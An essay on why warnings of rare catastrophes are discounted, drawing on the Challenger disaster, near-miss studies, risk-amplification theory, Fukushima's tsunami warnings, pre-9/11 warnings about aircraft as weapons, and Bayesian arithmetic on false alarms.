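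Engineers usually had to show that a launch was safe, but by then years of accepting damage meant that these engineers had to show that it was unsafe. According to *Power to Explore*, the Marshall center's official history, the commission blamed managers at Thiokol and Marshall for failing to tell senior shuttle officials about a hazard they knew of or should have known of. Vaughan thought that what happened was a mistake, not misconduct, and attributed much of the silence to the way information is lost as it goes up a hierarchy, since each level summarises for the next. The missing tracking number and the unanswered memos are consistent with either view, but Vaughan's better explains why the engineers, who had the most to lose from a failed joint and the least to gain from the schedule, had also signed off earlier flights.

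### Near misses that look like successes

A shuttle that landed safely with a burned O-ring had a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors read about the decisions of a space project's manager and then rated the manager. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed. NASA staff did the same, although their organisation had lost the shuttle Columbia five years earlier.

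The paper's other experiments tested what people would do next. In one, participants operating a simulated Mars rover chose whether to drive on through bad weather or stop. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on failures and gave half of the participants an extra paragraph about past near misses. Those who read it took the riskier option more often because the danger felt smaller to them.

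Some of this could be reasonable. If nobody knows the odds of a disaster, each safe outcome is slight evidence that they are low. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation before concluding that people were ignoring the role of chance. But when a disaster is rare, a run of safe flights is weak evidence that the risk is low. Feynman found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the programme. If the engineers were right, the chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely was 0.99^24, or about 79%. Both estimates made 24 safe flights likely, so those flights gave the managers very little reason to prefer their own figure.

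Near misses can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held among people with different amounts of experience of the hazards. A householder whose street flooded up to the doorstep could see the event either way, and that interpretation may affect their later precautions more than how high the water rose.

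The choices in these experiments were mostly hypothetical, so they do not show how large the effect is when a real launch is at stake. But they do suggest that it helps if an organisation gets people to describe close calls as events that nearly went wrong. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system that does this, through which American pilots and air traffic controllers can report close calls. The shuttle programme's procedures had the opposite effect because they ended with a ruling that the damage was acceptable.

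### Amplification and attenuation

Warnings reach the public through journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, any of whom may pass on a stronger or weaker message than they received. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) sets out a framework to explain why some dangers alarm the public and do great economic damage even though experts consider them minor. In this framework, people and institutions act as stations that receive signals about a risk and pass them on, adding or removing emphasis. Amplification can happen as the information travels and again when people respond to it, and their response can have further effects.

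In 1987 two scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open a radioactive source from an abandoned clinic. Four people died. More than 100,000 others queued for screening, which found contamination in about 250, and buyers elsewhere in Brazil avoided the region's farm produce. Roger Kasperson's *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (2012) describes such ripple effects and notes that groups can also attenuate a risk. He and Jeanne Kasperson discussed attenuation in 1991 under the name "hidden hazards". They argued that some hazards stay hidden because the harm is spread over large areas and long periods, and others because they fall on people with little influence or threaten values that a society does not want to question.

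Laboratory studies give good support for amplification. In a 2015 experiment by Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues, people passed information about the antibacterial chemical triclosan along chains of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and took on the views of those passing them along. Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran similar chains, starting from balanced information on topics that inspire different levels of dread. The messages grew more negative as they travelled, most of all on the high-dread topic, and showing people the original information again did little to correct them. These results suggest that the public does not always dismiss warnings of catastrophe, since talking about a dreaded danger seems to make it sound worse. The difficulty may be getting people to talk about the danger at all, which chain experiments cannot test because the researchers supply the topic.

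The Dutch scholar Arie Rip objected to the social amplification of risk framework in 1988, soon after it was published. The metaphor of amplification implies a true signal that experts measure and the public distorts. For contaminated food or low doses of radiation, an expert estimate can reasonably serve as the reference. For a speculative catastrophe, expert estimates may differ a thousandfold, so whether the public has amplified or attenuated the danger depends on which expert's estimate is the reference. The framework also explains alarm and indifference equally well after the fact, and its developers have generally presented it as a way of organising research, not as a theory that makes predictions.

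Organisations and publics also influence each other. A well-run industry with few accidents gives the public little reason to worry, and when public pressure falls, the industry has less reason to stay careful. The sociologist William Freudenburg argued in *Nothing Recedes Like Success* (1992) that organisations can amplify a risk itself in this way, not only people's perception of it. He called the loss of alertness an atrophy of vigilance.

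### Habits of not picturing the worst

The American sociologist Karen Cerulo offers a cultural reason why people do not discuss some dangers. In *Never Saw It Coming* (2006), she argues that people, and Americans especially, picture the best outcomes in far more detail than the worst. They also describe the best moments of their lives better than the worst ones. She calls this tendency positive asymmetry. Cerulo thinks communities teach it by keeping bad outcomes out of sight, describing them only vaguely or presenting them as something good, such as a chance to grow. Psychologists, by contrast, usually treat optimism as a feature of individual minds.

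Cerulo's evidence also includes groups that look for what might go wrong. Doctors and computer technicians learn to do this, and she credits such habits for the response to the respiratory disease SARS in 2003 and for the work on the "millennium bug", which threatened to make computers misread the year 2000. She contrasts these successes with the Challenger disaster. Quiggin (2006), in *Draft Review of Cerulo*, finds that her argument fits Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when officials seemed baffled by a flood that experts had long predicted.

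The millennium bug is also a problem for Cerulo's argument. The economist Quiggin argued that much of the spending on it was unnecessary, since countries that did little came through about as well. If he is right, the technicians overestimated the danger, and the case does not show that picturing the worst improves judgement. Her thesis is also hard to reconcile with the public's readiness to dread nuclear power or terrorism. It fits settings where optimism is part of the job, such as a company planning a launch, better than it fits a whole country.

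The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that no society can worry about everything, so each selects the fears that support its way of life, usually fears of dangers it can blame on somebody. Douglas had studied the Lele of what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, who faced many deadly diseases but gave special attention to lightning, barrenness and bronchitis, and blamed them on particular kinds of wrongdoing. The theory sorts social settings by how strongly people belong to a group and how far rules prescribe what they do. People in hierarchies fear disorder and trust experts. Individualists, who live by competition, regard most warnings as an excuse to interfere with markets. Egalitarian groups, with firm boundaries but few internal ranks, need an outside threat to keep members loyal, and they find it in industries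 that could destroy nature. Fatalists, bound by rules but belonging to no group, see little point in worrying about dangers they cannot control.

On this view, listeners reject a warning because of the changes it would justify. A prediction of environmental collapse, for example, is also a case against large companies. When researchers tried to measure this effect, however, it was small. In 1998 Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris published a survey that scored 1,022 French people on the four outlooks and asked them about 20 risks. The outlooks explained at most 6% of the variation in how people judged the risks. Defenders reply that the theory concerns institutions and that a questionnaire questions people outside them. They may be right, but this makes the theory harder to test.

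Explaining why a group fears something does not show whether the fear is justified. Douglas and Wildavsky wrote mainly to explain the rise of the American environmental movement, but their method could also explain why chemical companies found the movement's warnings unconvincing.

### Judging the warner

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R.P. Eddy proposed a way for decision-makers to tell which warnings to take seriously. They call an expert whose correct warning goes unheeded a Cassandra, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. Clarke told Big Think that their criteria cover the warner, the decision-maker, the issue and the critics. A warner worth hearing has proven expertise and argues from data. Such people typically hand their data to other experts and ask them to find the mistake, Clarke told an audience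 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to MIT News. The warning often concerns a disaster that people discount because it has never happened, a tendency Clarke calls "first occurrence syndrome". Decision-makers should also check whether critics have answered the evidence or only called the conclusion unlikely.

Clarke and Eddy include the Fukushima nuclear accident among their cases, and its record is detailed enough to test the criteria. In 2002 a Japanese government panel concluded that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where historians had no record of one. In 2008 engineers working for the Tokyo Electric Power Company, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, used that conclusion to calculate that a wave at the site could reach 15.7 metres. The company had prepared for 5.7 metres. Its managers asked a society of civil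 engineers to study the question further. In June 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura told a government safety committee that a tsunami in the year 869 had left deposits far inland, and asked why the company had not taken it into account. On 11 March 2011 waves of about 14 metres flooded the plant and disabled its cooling, and three reactors melted down.

Okamura does well on the criteria. He was an expert in the right field and had physical evidence that others could check. The company's representative questioned how much damage the ancient earthquake had done, but nobody refuted the evidence from the deposits. The decision-makers had spread responsibility among a company, a regulator and a professional society, so each could wait for another to act. As in Clarke's description, no modern tsunami there had come close to the predicted height, although *Cassandra, Prometheus, and Hubris* (2015)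 points to a thousand-year record of giant tsunamis in Japan.

The warning passed the test, but it was still unclear what the company should have done. The 2008 calculation assumed a smaller earthquake than the one that struck, so its figure was close partly by luck. A Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence in 2019, finding that the 2002 assessment was not reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant down, and Japan's Supreme Court let the acquittals stand in 2025. In a 2022 civil case, other judges held former executives liable for failing to act on the same estimates, but a higher court later reversed that ruling. The judges disagreed about how much weight the warning deserved, even though they knew the outcome and had years to read the documents.

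A review on the blog Bayesian Investor (2018) complained that little of the book explains how to recognise good warnings, and that its authors seem better at choosing them than at explaining how they do it. They drew their criteria largely from people whose warnings had proved right, so it is unclear from the criteria how many mistaken experts would also meet them. Clarke's invitation to check the data is also less useful for a danger that has left no deposits to examine.

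Another nuclear plant on the same coast shows that people can act on a warning without being certain it is right. In 2007 Ibaraki prefecture, south of Fukushima, published a new tsunami estimate that was higher than the one used at the Tokai plant. The plant's owner began raising the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. To justify the work, it needed only to believe that a higher wave was possible and that the wall was worth the money. The work was not quite complete when a wave of about 5.4 metres arrived in March 2011. Water got in and disabled one of the three emergency generators, but the other two kept running and the reactor cooled down safely.

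## Warnings about aircraft as weapons before 11 September 2001

Between 1994 and 2001, the idea of terrorists flying airliners into buildings came up in a prisoner's confession, tips from informers, a government lawyer's memo and officials' own planning. The American government did not hear it from anyone who could show doubters the evidence, as the geologist who warned of a tsunami at Fukushima could. Most of the officials who considered the idea set it aside, and many had a reason for doing so.

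On 11 September 2001, 19 members of al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist terrorist organisation, hijacked four airliners in the eastern United States. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, the headquarters of the American military. The fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter in the 2004 report of the independent national 9/11 Commission, examines what officials could reasonably have known. It begins with a caution that hindsight makes the events leading to a disaster easy to see and obscures everything else. This caution also applies to the Commission's own list of warnings, because its staff could search more than 2.5 million pages of documents for early mentions of aircraft, and nobody has searched as hard for warnings about attacks that al-Qaeda never made.

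### Hijackers, a prisoner and a fear of bombs, 1994 to 1997

The idea of using an aircraft as a weapon predates al-Qaeda. In 1974 Samuel Byck tried to seize an airliner near Baltimore and make its pilots crash it into the White House. Police shot him, and he killed himself while the plane was still on the ground. In 1994 a private plane crashed on the White House lawn.

In December 1994 Algerian militants hijacked an Air France airliner and placed explosives around the cabin. French police stormed the plane in Marseille. The 9/11 Commission thought the hijackers most likely meant to blow it up over Paris. According to the Commission's *Notes*, the better-known story that they meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower came from press speculation about a passenger's report of what the hijackers had discussed.

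Rear Admiral Cathal Flynn, who ran security at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said at the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2004) on aviation security that he had asked a French police inspector about the Eiffel Tower. The inspector told him that the hijackers and hostages seemed to have been growing attached to each other, which did not suggest a plan to kill everyone. Flynn also could not see how hijackers would force a pilot to fly into an occupied building, since a pilot facing death anyway could bring the plane down in a field or river. It did not occur to him that a member of al-Qaeda might be a trained pilot and take the controls himself. As far as the Commission's staff knew, no terrorist had ever flown a commercial jet in an attack.

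While in custody early in 1995, Abdul Hakim Murad told police in Manila about an idea for crashing a plane into CIA headquarters. Murad was an accomplice of Ramzi Yousef, who organised the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, and the two had been plotting to put bombs on American airliners over the Pacific. After September 2001 some Philippine officials said that Murad had confessed to much more, including a plan for pilots trained in the United States to hit the World Trade Center. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence from before the attacks that he had mentioned other pilots or any target except the CIA. According to a 1995 police report, the idea came from a casual conversation with Yousef, and there was no specific plan for carrying it out.

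Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who later planned the 2001 attacks, told interrogators that he and Yousef had speculated at that time about striking the World Trade Center and the CIA with planes, but had done no more than that. He also said he had never discussed his own plan with Murad. If he was telling the truth, Murad's confession revealed an idea that these men were considering, but not a plot that anyone could have stopped. American officials concentrated on the bombs. The FAA told airlines not to carry several of Yousef's associates, including Mohammed, because intelligence reports had tied them to the bomb plot. Flynn thought the Manila case was, if anything, evidence against the likelihood of suicide attacks, because the plotters had gone to great trouble to survive.

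In July 1995 the American intelligence agencies jointly predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States. They listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable targets, and said that the 1993 World Trade Center bombers had wanted to kill many people. They forecast the possible targets and motives well, but did not suggest that terrorists might use aircraft to attack the buildings.

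A year later TWA Flight 800 crashed off New York, and many people wrongly suspected a bomb. President Bill Clinton appointed a commission on aviation security under Vice President Al Gore. It consulted experts widely, and its members included the heads of the CIA and the FBI, but its report did not mention suicide hijackings or aircraft as weapons. Like most of the experts, the commission worried about bombs. A bomb had destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland in 1988, killing 270 people, and hijackings had killed far fewer. Bombs were also expensive to stop. Flynn told the 9/11 Commission that the country needed at least 1,000 machines to detect explosives in luggage, at $1 million each, and had roughly $50 million a year for them. At that rate, buying the machines would take 20 years. Gore's commission did criticise lax screening of passengers, which would have mattered for any kind of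 hijacking.

### Two tips and an exercise, 1998

By March 1998 the FAA's security office had begun to consider a possible suicide hijacking in the United States. That August the intelligence agencies heard that some Libyans wanted to fly a plane into the World Trade Center. An FAA security official thought this unlikely, because Libyan planes could fly only within a restricted area and none had the necessary range. In September a source walked into an American consulate in East Asia and described a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city.

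Nobody could corroborate either report. The FAA closed its file on the Libyans in September 1999, by which time officials also doubted the source. Claudio Manno, the FAA's director of intelligence in 2001, testified that the FBI had investigated and discredited both reports. The FBI told the FAA this orally, and Manno did not think it had shared any paperwork.

The Libyan report stands out in hindsight because it gave the right building, but nothing in the Commission's account connects it with the later attacks, and the dates make a connection unlikely. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, whose account varied in its details, said that bin Laden approved the plan in late 1998 or early 1999, which was after both tips had arrived. The investigators who discredited the tips were probably right about them. Their mistake, if they made one, was to also drop the question the tips had raised of how to stop such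 an attack.

Richard Clarke, who later proposed the criteria for recognising a Cassandra, was then coordinating counter-terrorism at the White House. He had worried about attacks by aircraft since the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta, when he tried to arrange air defences with Treasury Department equipment because the Defense Department would not contribute any. In late 1998 he ran a paper exercise to show how weak the defences around Washington were. In his scenario, terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards the capital. Clarke asked officials from the Pentagon, the FAA and the Secret Service what they could do. The Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters from a base in Virginia, but would need the president's permission to shoot and had no procedure for getting it. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

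Clarke later said that he owed his awareness of this danger more to Tom Clancy's novels than to warnings from the intelligence agencies. In one of them, published in 1994, a pilot crashes an airliner into the Capitol. Fiction gave Clarke a scenario to work with, whereas people who complain that a warning sounds like a film fear that the resemblance makes it easier to dismiss. His experience doesn't show how fiction affects people in general, and the colleagues he was trying to persuade may have reacted differently.

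On 4 December 1998 the CIA told Clinton in his daily intelligence briefing that bin Laden was involved in planning a hijacking to free prisoners, including Omar Abdel Rahman, the "Blind Sheikh", whom an American court had convicted of plotting attacks in New York. This was the kind of hijacking that officials already knew, in which the hijackers land, hold the passengers and make demands.

### "An option of last resort"

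In August 1999 the FAA's intelligence analysts summarised what they knew about the threat of a hijacking by bin Laden's followers. One of the main scenarios they identified was a "suicide hijacking operation". They judged it unlikely because it offered no "opportunity for dialogue" through which al-Qaeda could win the release of Rahman and other prisoners, and they considered it "an option of last resort".

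The analysts had evidence for this, including the briefing of the previous December. Their conclusion followed if al-Qaeda wanted to bargain, but its record gave strong reasons to doubt that. A year earlier it had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people, without making any demands. The attackers had used trucks and been prepared to die. The 9/11 Commission argued that it was no great leap from suicide attacks with trucks to suicide attacks with planes. It also noted that the CIA, which knew far more about al-Qaeda's aims than the FAA did, wrote no analysis of possible hijackings.

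A few people did work on the problem. In late 1999 an EgyptAir airliner crashed off Massachusetts, most plausibly because a pilot had deliberately flown it into the sea. Early in 2000 Clarke devoted most of a meeting of his counter-terrorism group to a possible hijacking by al-Qaeda. That March a lawyer at the Justice Department, apparently on his own initiative, wrote a 34-page memo on the legal problems of shooting down a civilian aircraft over the United States. He noted that a fully fuelled Boeing 747 could destroy almost any building in the world, but he did not warn that anyone planned such an attack.

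The FAA gave airlines and airports a presentation on terrorism in 2000 and early 2001, and distributed it on about 700 CD-ROMs. The agency's analysts wrote that hijackers who wanted to trade hostages for prisoners would find it harder to operate inside the United States, but that a domestic flight would probably suit them better if they wanted "to commit suicide in a spectacular explosion". The analysts discounted this danger, writing, "Fortunately, we have no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction."

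Hearing nothing about a plot is strong evidence against it only if someone would probably have noticed the plot. If the agencies would detect half of all such plots and no false reports arrived, hearing nothing should halve the odds that a plot exists. If they would detect only one in ten, it should lower the odds by only a tenth. The FAA had reason to think it was closer to the second case. It received a good deal of intelligence from abroad but little from the FBI about the United States, and Manno had complained that the FBI could report on a street in Kabul but not on Atlanta. Flynn pressed the FBI for more until he feared he was making its officials angry. They assured him that they would tell him of any threat to aviation.

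### The Pentagon scenario and the summer of 2001

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which guards American and Canadian airspace, had also considered aircraft as weapons. It held exercises in which planes flew in from abroad, perhaps carrying a weapon of mass destruction. During planning for an exercise called Positive Force 01, someone proposed adding a hijacked foreign airliner that would crash into the Pentagon. The planners dropped the proposal early on because they thought it was too unrealistic and would distract too much from the exercise's subject, a war in Korea.

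This episode comes closest to ridicule of a correct prediction, but the planners assumed that a hijacked plane would come from overseas, which would give them time to identify its target and send up fighters. The planes in September 2001 took off from Boston, Newark and Washington. An exercise with a plane crossing the Atlantic might have taught NORAD to take hijacked airliners seriously, but it would not have tested a defence against the actual attack.

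In the summer of 2001, reports that al-Qaeda was about to strike grew more frequent, though most pointed to attacks overseas. The FAA urged airlines to be careful and sent out several notices, including a warning in late July that terrorist groups were planning and training for hijackings, but it made no major change to its defences against hijacking. Also in July, an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested that the Bureau look at possible terrorists training in civil aviation, but the FAA did not learn of his memo until well after the attacks.

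On 6 August 2001 President George W. Bush received a daily briefing entitled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US", which mentioned hijackings but not the use of planes as weapons. Later that month officials in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour had alarmed people at his flight school. On 23 August the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, received a briefing on the case headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The briefing had no effect on the warnings, because nobody had been asked to look out for pilots.

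### The reasons officials gave

The judgement that hijackers wanted to bargain did the most damage, because airline procedures were based on it. Crews learned not to resist a hijacker and to discourage passengers from resisting, so that the plane could land safely. Cockpit doors were easy to get through, and air marshals flew almost entirely on international routes. FAA rules allowed knives with blades shorter than four inches. According to the 9/11 Commission, a computer system that selected passengers for extra attention picked out ten of the 19 hijackers. The only consequence was that airline staff checked their hold luggage or kept it off the plane until they had boarded. The hijackers could exploit these arrangements because officials had designed them for attackers who wanted to survive.

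The NORAD planners made a narrower decision when they called the scenario unrealistic. They had to run an exercise about Korea and could reasonably refuse to turn it into one about hijacking. But once they had rejected the scenario for that exercise, there was no other forum in which to consider it.

Officials also asked for corroboration. Manno's staff picked out between 100 and 200 classified reports a day for closer attention and had several hundred files open at once. The FAA wanted a report to be specific and credible before acting on it. That standard was sensible for deciding whether to cancel a particular flight, but it could not have led anyone to strengthen cockpit doors, because informers do not report general weaknesses in aircraft. Bob Kerrey, a member of the Commission, asked the FAA's witnesses whether they needed a memo from the terrorists announcing their plan.

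No agency was responsible for stopping such an attack. Manno said that his office supplied intelligence and did not recommend security measures. The FBI treated terrorism mainly as something to investigate, NORAD watched for threats from outside the country, and the CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not study how a terrorist might use an aircraft as a weapon. The FAA received reports that mentioned aircraft and responded to specific threats, but did not examine the defences as a whole. Clarke's 1998 exercise had exposed this gap, because the Pentagon had fighters but no way to get permission to use them.

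### What the public was worried about

There was little outside pressure to look again. As far as the 9/11 Commission could determine, no polling organisation asked about terrorism in a major national survey in 2000 or in the first eight months of 2001. Terrorism was not an important subject in the 2000 presidential campaign, and Congress and the press paid little attention to it. The lack of poll questions is indirect evidence of public opinion, since it reflects what pollsters thought was on people's minds. A Fox News poll at the end of the 1990s provides more direct evidence, as 78% of respondents said that poor maintenance was a greater threat to airline safety than terrorism.

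This was a reasonable conclusion from recent experience. Nobody had bombed or hijacked an American airliner for more than ten years, and before September 2001 al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. Travellers were complaining about delays, and Congress was debating a passengers' bill of rights. Some aviation officials took the quiet decade as proof that their checkpoints worked, although government inspectors had reported serious weaknesses in them for 20 years. This fits Freudenburg's concept of the atrophy of vigilance. Hardly anyone had suggested to the public that terrorists might crash airliners into buildings, so the public had not mocked the idea.

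Some people inside the government ridiculed concern about al-Qaeda in general, rather than warnings about aircraft specifically. According to a staff statement at the 9/11 Commission's *Eighth Public Hearing* (2004), members of the CIA unit that tracked bin Laden felt that their colleagues mocked their zeal. In the summer of 2001, two experienced officers at the Counterterrorist Center were so afraid of a disaster that they considered resigning and going public. A public warning from them might have changed opinion, but they could not have warned of attacks with airliners because they did not know of the plan.

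### Was it a failure of imagination?

The 9/11 Commission concluded that the attacks had revealed four kinds of failure, "in imagination, policy, capabilities, and management". It wrote that the possibility of using a plane as a weapon was "imaginable, and imagined", although people remember the failure of imagination best and often take it to mean that nobody had thought of this. The Commission criticised the government for having no regular way to analyse such possibilities and then take precautions against them.

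Clarke's testimony is the main evidence against blaming a lack of imagination. He thought a warning about a suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among many, because there were tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about al-Qaeda and other terrorists. Researchers who study surprise attacks call this the problem of telling signals from noise. On this view, even an imaginative official would have had no reason to pick out the few reports about aircraft.

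Clarke's point explains why nobody recognised a particular report as the important one. It explains less convincingly why nobody studied the weakness, since that did not require choosing among reports. After Pearl Harbor, intelligence analysts had developed methods for guarding against surprise attack, which the Commission reduced to four steps: thinking about how an enemy might attack, identifying signs that would reveal the most dangerous kinds of attack, collecting intelligence on those signs, and arranging defences or at least an earlier warning. The Commission found that the agencies had not regularly applied these methods to al-Qaeda. It wanted to make imagination a routine, even bureaucratic, part of government work.

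It uses the attack itself as an example. An analyst who imagined terrorists using a large jet as a missile would soon have seen that their greatest difficulty was finding someone who could fly it and was willing to die. The obvious warning sign would then have been suspicious people learning to fly large jets or trying to buy advanced flight simulators. If the agencies had been watching for this, they might have given the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest the attention they needed.

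The example is persuasive partly because the Commission knew which attack to choose. Flynn's office also had to consider missiles fired from the ground, bombs in cargo and nerve gas in the cabin, and each would have had its own list of signs. The agencies had applied their methods to one threat, al-Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That was a reasonable fear, but al-Qaeda attacked with knives and airliners. Routinely imagining possible attacks therefore does not guarantee that agencies will prepare for the right disaster.

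A serious study of aircraft as weapons would have cost little, but the Counterterrorist Center had only 30 to 40 analysts, who spent most of their time helping to collect intelligence. In 2001 it created a small branch to study the broader terrorist threat, and the branch's new chief started work on 10 September. Some of the precautions that the Commission thought a serious study might have suggested, such as stronger cockpit doors and searches of passengers flagged by the computer screening system, would also have helped against ordinary hijackers, so officials could have justified them without expecting suicide attacks.

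Officials failed to imagine the scale of an attack. In a note of 4 September 2001, Clarke urged the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, to picture the day after al-Qaeda had killed hundreds of Americans, not thousands. He described a rival view in the government that al-Qaeda was a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. Anyone who held that view would have found an invasion of Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda had its bases, grossly disproportionate, and officials in both the Clinton and Bush administrations regarded one as practically inconceivable. Clarke also conceded that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if Bush had accepted it at once, so it is hard to blame them on a failure to listen to him.

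### What officials said afterwards

In May 2002 the press learned that Bush's briefing of 6 August 2001 had mentioned hijackings. According to PBS (2002), the White House spokesman Ari Fleischer said that the FAA had received general information about hijackings but no specific, detailed warnings. In the White House's *National Security Advisor Holds Press Briefing* (2002), Rice said "I don't think anybody could have predicted" that these people would use a hijacked plane as a missile, and that all the reporting had concerned "traditional hijacking". When a journalist there asked about the Philippine and Eiffel Tower cases, she replied that they had not come up in the president's briefings.

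Four months later, a reporter reminded Rice of the 1998 reports. The White House's *Remarks by the National Security Advisor Dr. Condoleezza Rice* (2002) records her answer: "Somebody did imagine it. Right." She said she had not known of the reports until well after the attacks, and she asked how anyone could have weighed them against hundreds of reports about car bombs.

Her first statement was wrong if she meant that nobody could have thought of the method, since FAA analysts had described it in 1999 and Clarke had built an exercise around a version of it. It was reasonable if she meant that nobody could have forecast these attacks, since the Commission's staff found no credible, specific intelligence that any group was plotting to use hijacked airliners as weapons in the United States. Her comparison with car bombs was a better defence, because she acknowledged the warnings and gave a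 reason for attending to others. That reason could explain why the government did not predict the attack, but not why it had no plan for one.

Jane Garvey, who had run the FAA, made a similar claim in 2004, testifying that the agency had no credible or specific information that such an attack was planned "or even possible" in the United States. Government Executive's *Panel highlights FAA failures before terrorist attacks* reported that Tim Roemer, a member of the Commission, thought the FAA's own presentation contradicted her. He was right that the FAA had information that such an attack was possible, since the analysts had explained why suicidal hijackers would prefer a domestic flight, but the agency had no information about a plan, as Garvey said.

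Newspapers simplified the story in the other direction. The Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Suicide Hijacking Idea Was Ignored*, but reported in the article's first sentence that aviation authorities had considered the idea as early as 1998 and discounted it. "Ignored" fairly describes the CIA's treatment of the idea, since its analysts never studied how terrorists might use a plane, but the FAA's analysts did study it and reached the wrong conclusion.

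## False alarms, prevented disasters and when dismissal is justified

The officials who set aside the idea of suicide hijackings before September 2001 were also receiving tens of thousands of other warnings about terrorism, almost all of which came to nothing. Critics who think the officials should have acted on the reports about aircraft need to explain what they should have done about the rest. Roberta Wohlstetter and Richard Betts, two scholars of surprise attack, made the best-known defence of officials in this position, and simple arithmetic partly supports it.

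### Signals and noise

Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, in Hawaii, on 7 December 1941 and killed about 2,400 people. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year, and in January 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo had passed on a rumour that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter, a historian at the research institute RAND, explained the surprise in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) with two terms from communications engineering. A signal is evidence that points to what the enemy is going to do, and noise is evidence that is misleading or irrelevant. Officials in 1941 had plenty of both signals and noise but no way to tell which was which.

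Other warnings concerned the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and, most often, the Panama Canal, according to History News Network. Japan attacked the first two but never the canal. An investigator who knows that Japan attacked Pearl Harbor can discard the reports about Panama, but an officer who did so in November 1941 would have been discarding the most common warning he had. Wohlstetter thought it "much easier after the event" to sort the relevant evidence from the rest.

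Historians have disputed how much noise there was. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, argued in 1991 that the Americans had too little evidence, since no Japanese message they had read mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. On either view, officials could not have named the target, but they could have taken general precautions. Washington had warned its commanders in the Pacific to expect war. The army in Hawaii responded by parking its planes close together to protect them from saboteurs, which made them easy to bomb.

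Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reorganisation can abolish intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and leaders often reject correct estimates. He thought leaders' psychology did more harm than analysts' failure to find the relevant facts. He found the usual remedies, such as always assuming the worst or appointing a devil's advocate, either impractical or likely to create new problems. A more sensitive warning system will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and leaders who have sat through many false alarms respond less to the next warning. The CIA's review of his 2007 book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, supports his view that a "zero defects" standard gets in the way of useful reform.

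People sometimes draw too strong a conclusion from Betts's argument. If some failures are bound to happen, a single failure does not prove that anyone was incompetent. But that particular failure may still have been avoidable, just as a driver who crashes is not excused because some drivers were certain to crash that year.

### Why most warnings of rare events are false

Betts repeats a story about a man who worked in the British Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950. Every year, the man said, worried colleagues came to him predicting war: "I denied it each time. I was only wrong twice." He was right about 96% of the time, but his advice was worthless in the two years when it mattered. His colleagues were right in those two years and wrong in all the others. Both records are what one should expect when people predict rare events.

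Suppose an agency reviews 100,000 situations in which an enemy might be about to attack, and an attack is coming in one of every 1,000. Its analysts warn of 90% of the real attacks (their hit rate), but they also warn of an attack in 5% of the situations where none is coming (their false-alarm rate).

| | Attack coming | No attack coming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts warn | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
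| Analysts do not warn | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,085 warnings, 90 are correct, or about 1.8%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer: (0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018. Although the analysts are good at their job, a leader who replied "probably not" to every warning would be right 98 times in 100. Training the analysts to catch every attack would raise the share of correct warnings only to 2%. For half of the warnings to be correct, they would have to cut their false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09%.

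The warning is still informative because it multiplies the odds of an attack by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 18 here, raising the probability from 0.1% to 1.8%. A second warning from analysts who worked independently would raise it to about 24%, but would add very little if they had only read the same reports. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Pate-Cornell, 2015) treats the analyst's problem this way, as updating an initial probability on signals that may or may not be independent, then choosing whether to alert the leader now or wait to learn more.

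Someone who raises the alarm in every situation has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%. The ratio of the two is one, so their warnings do not change the probability of the danger. A listener may reasonably disregard such a person, but the danger is still as likely as its base rate.

### When to act on a warning that is probably false

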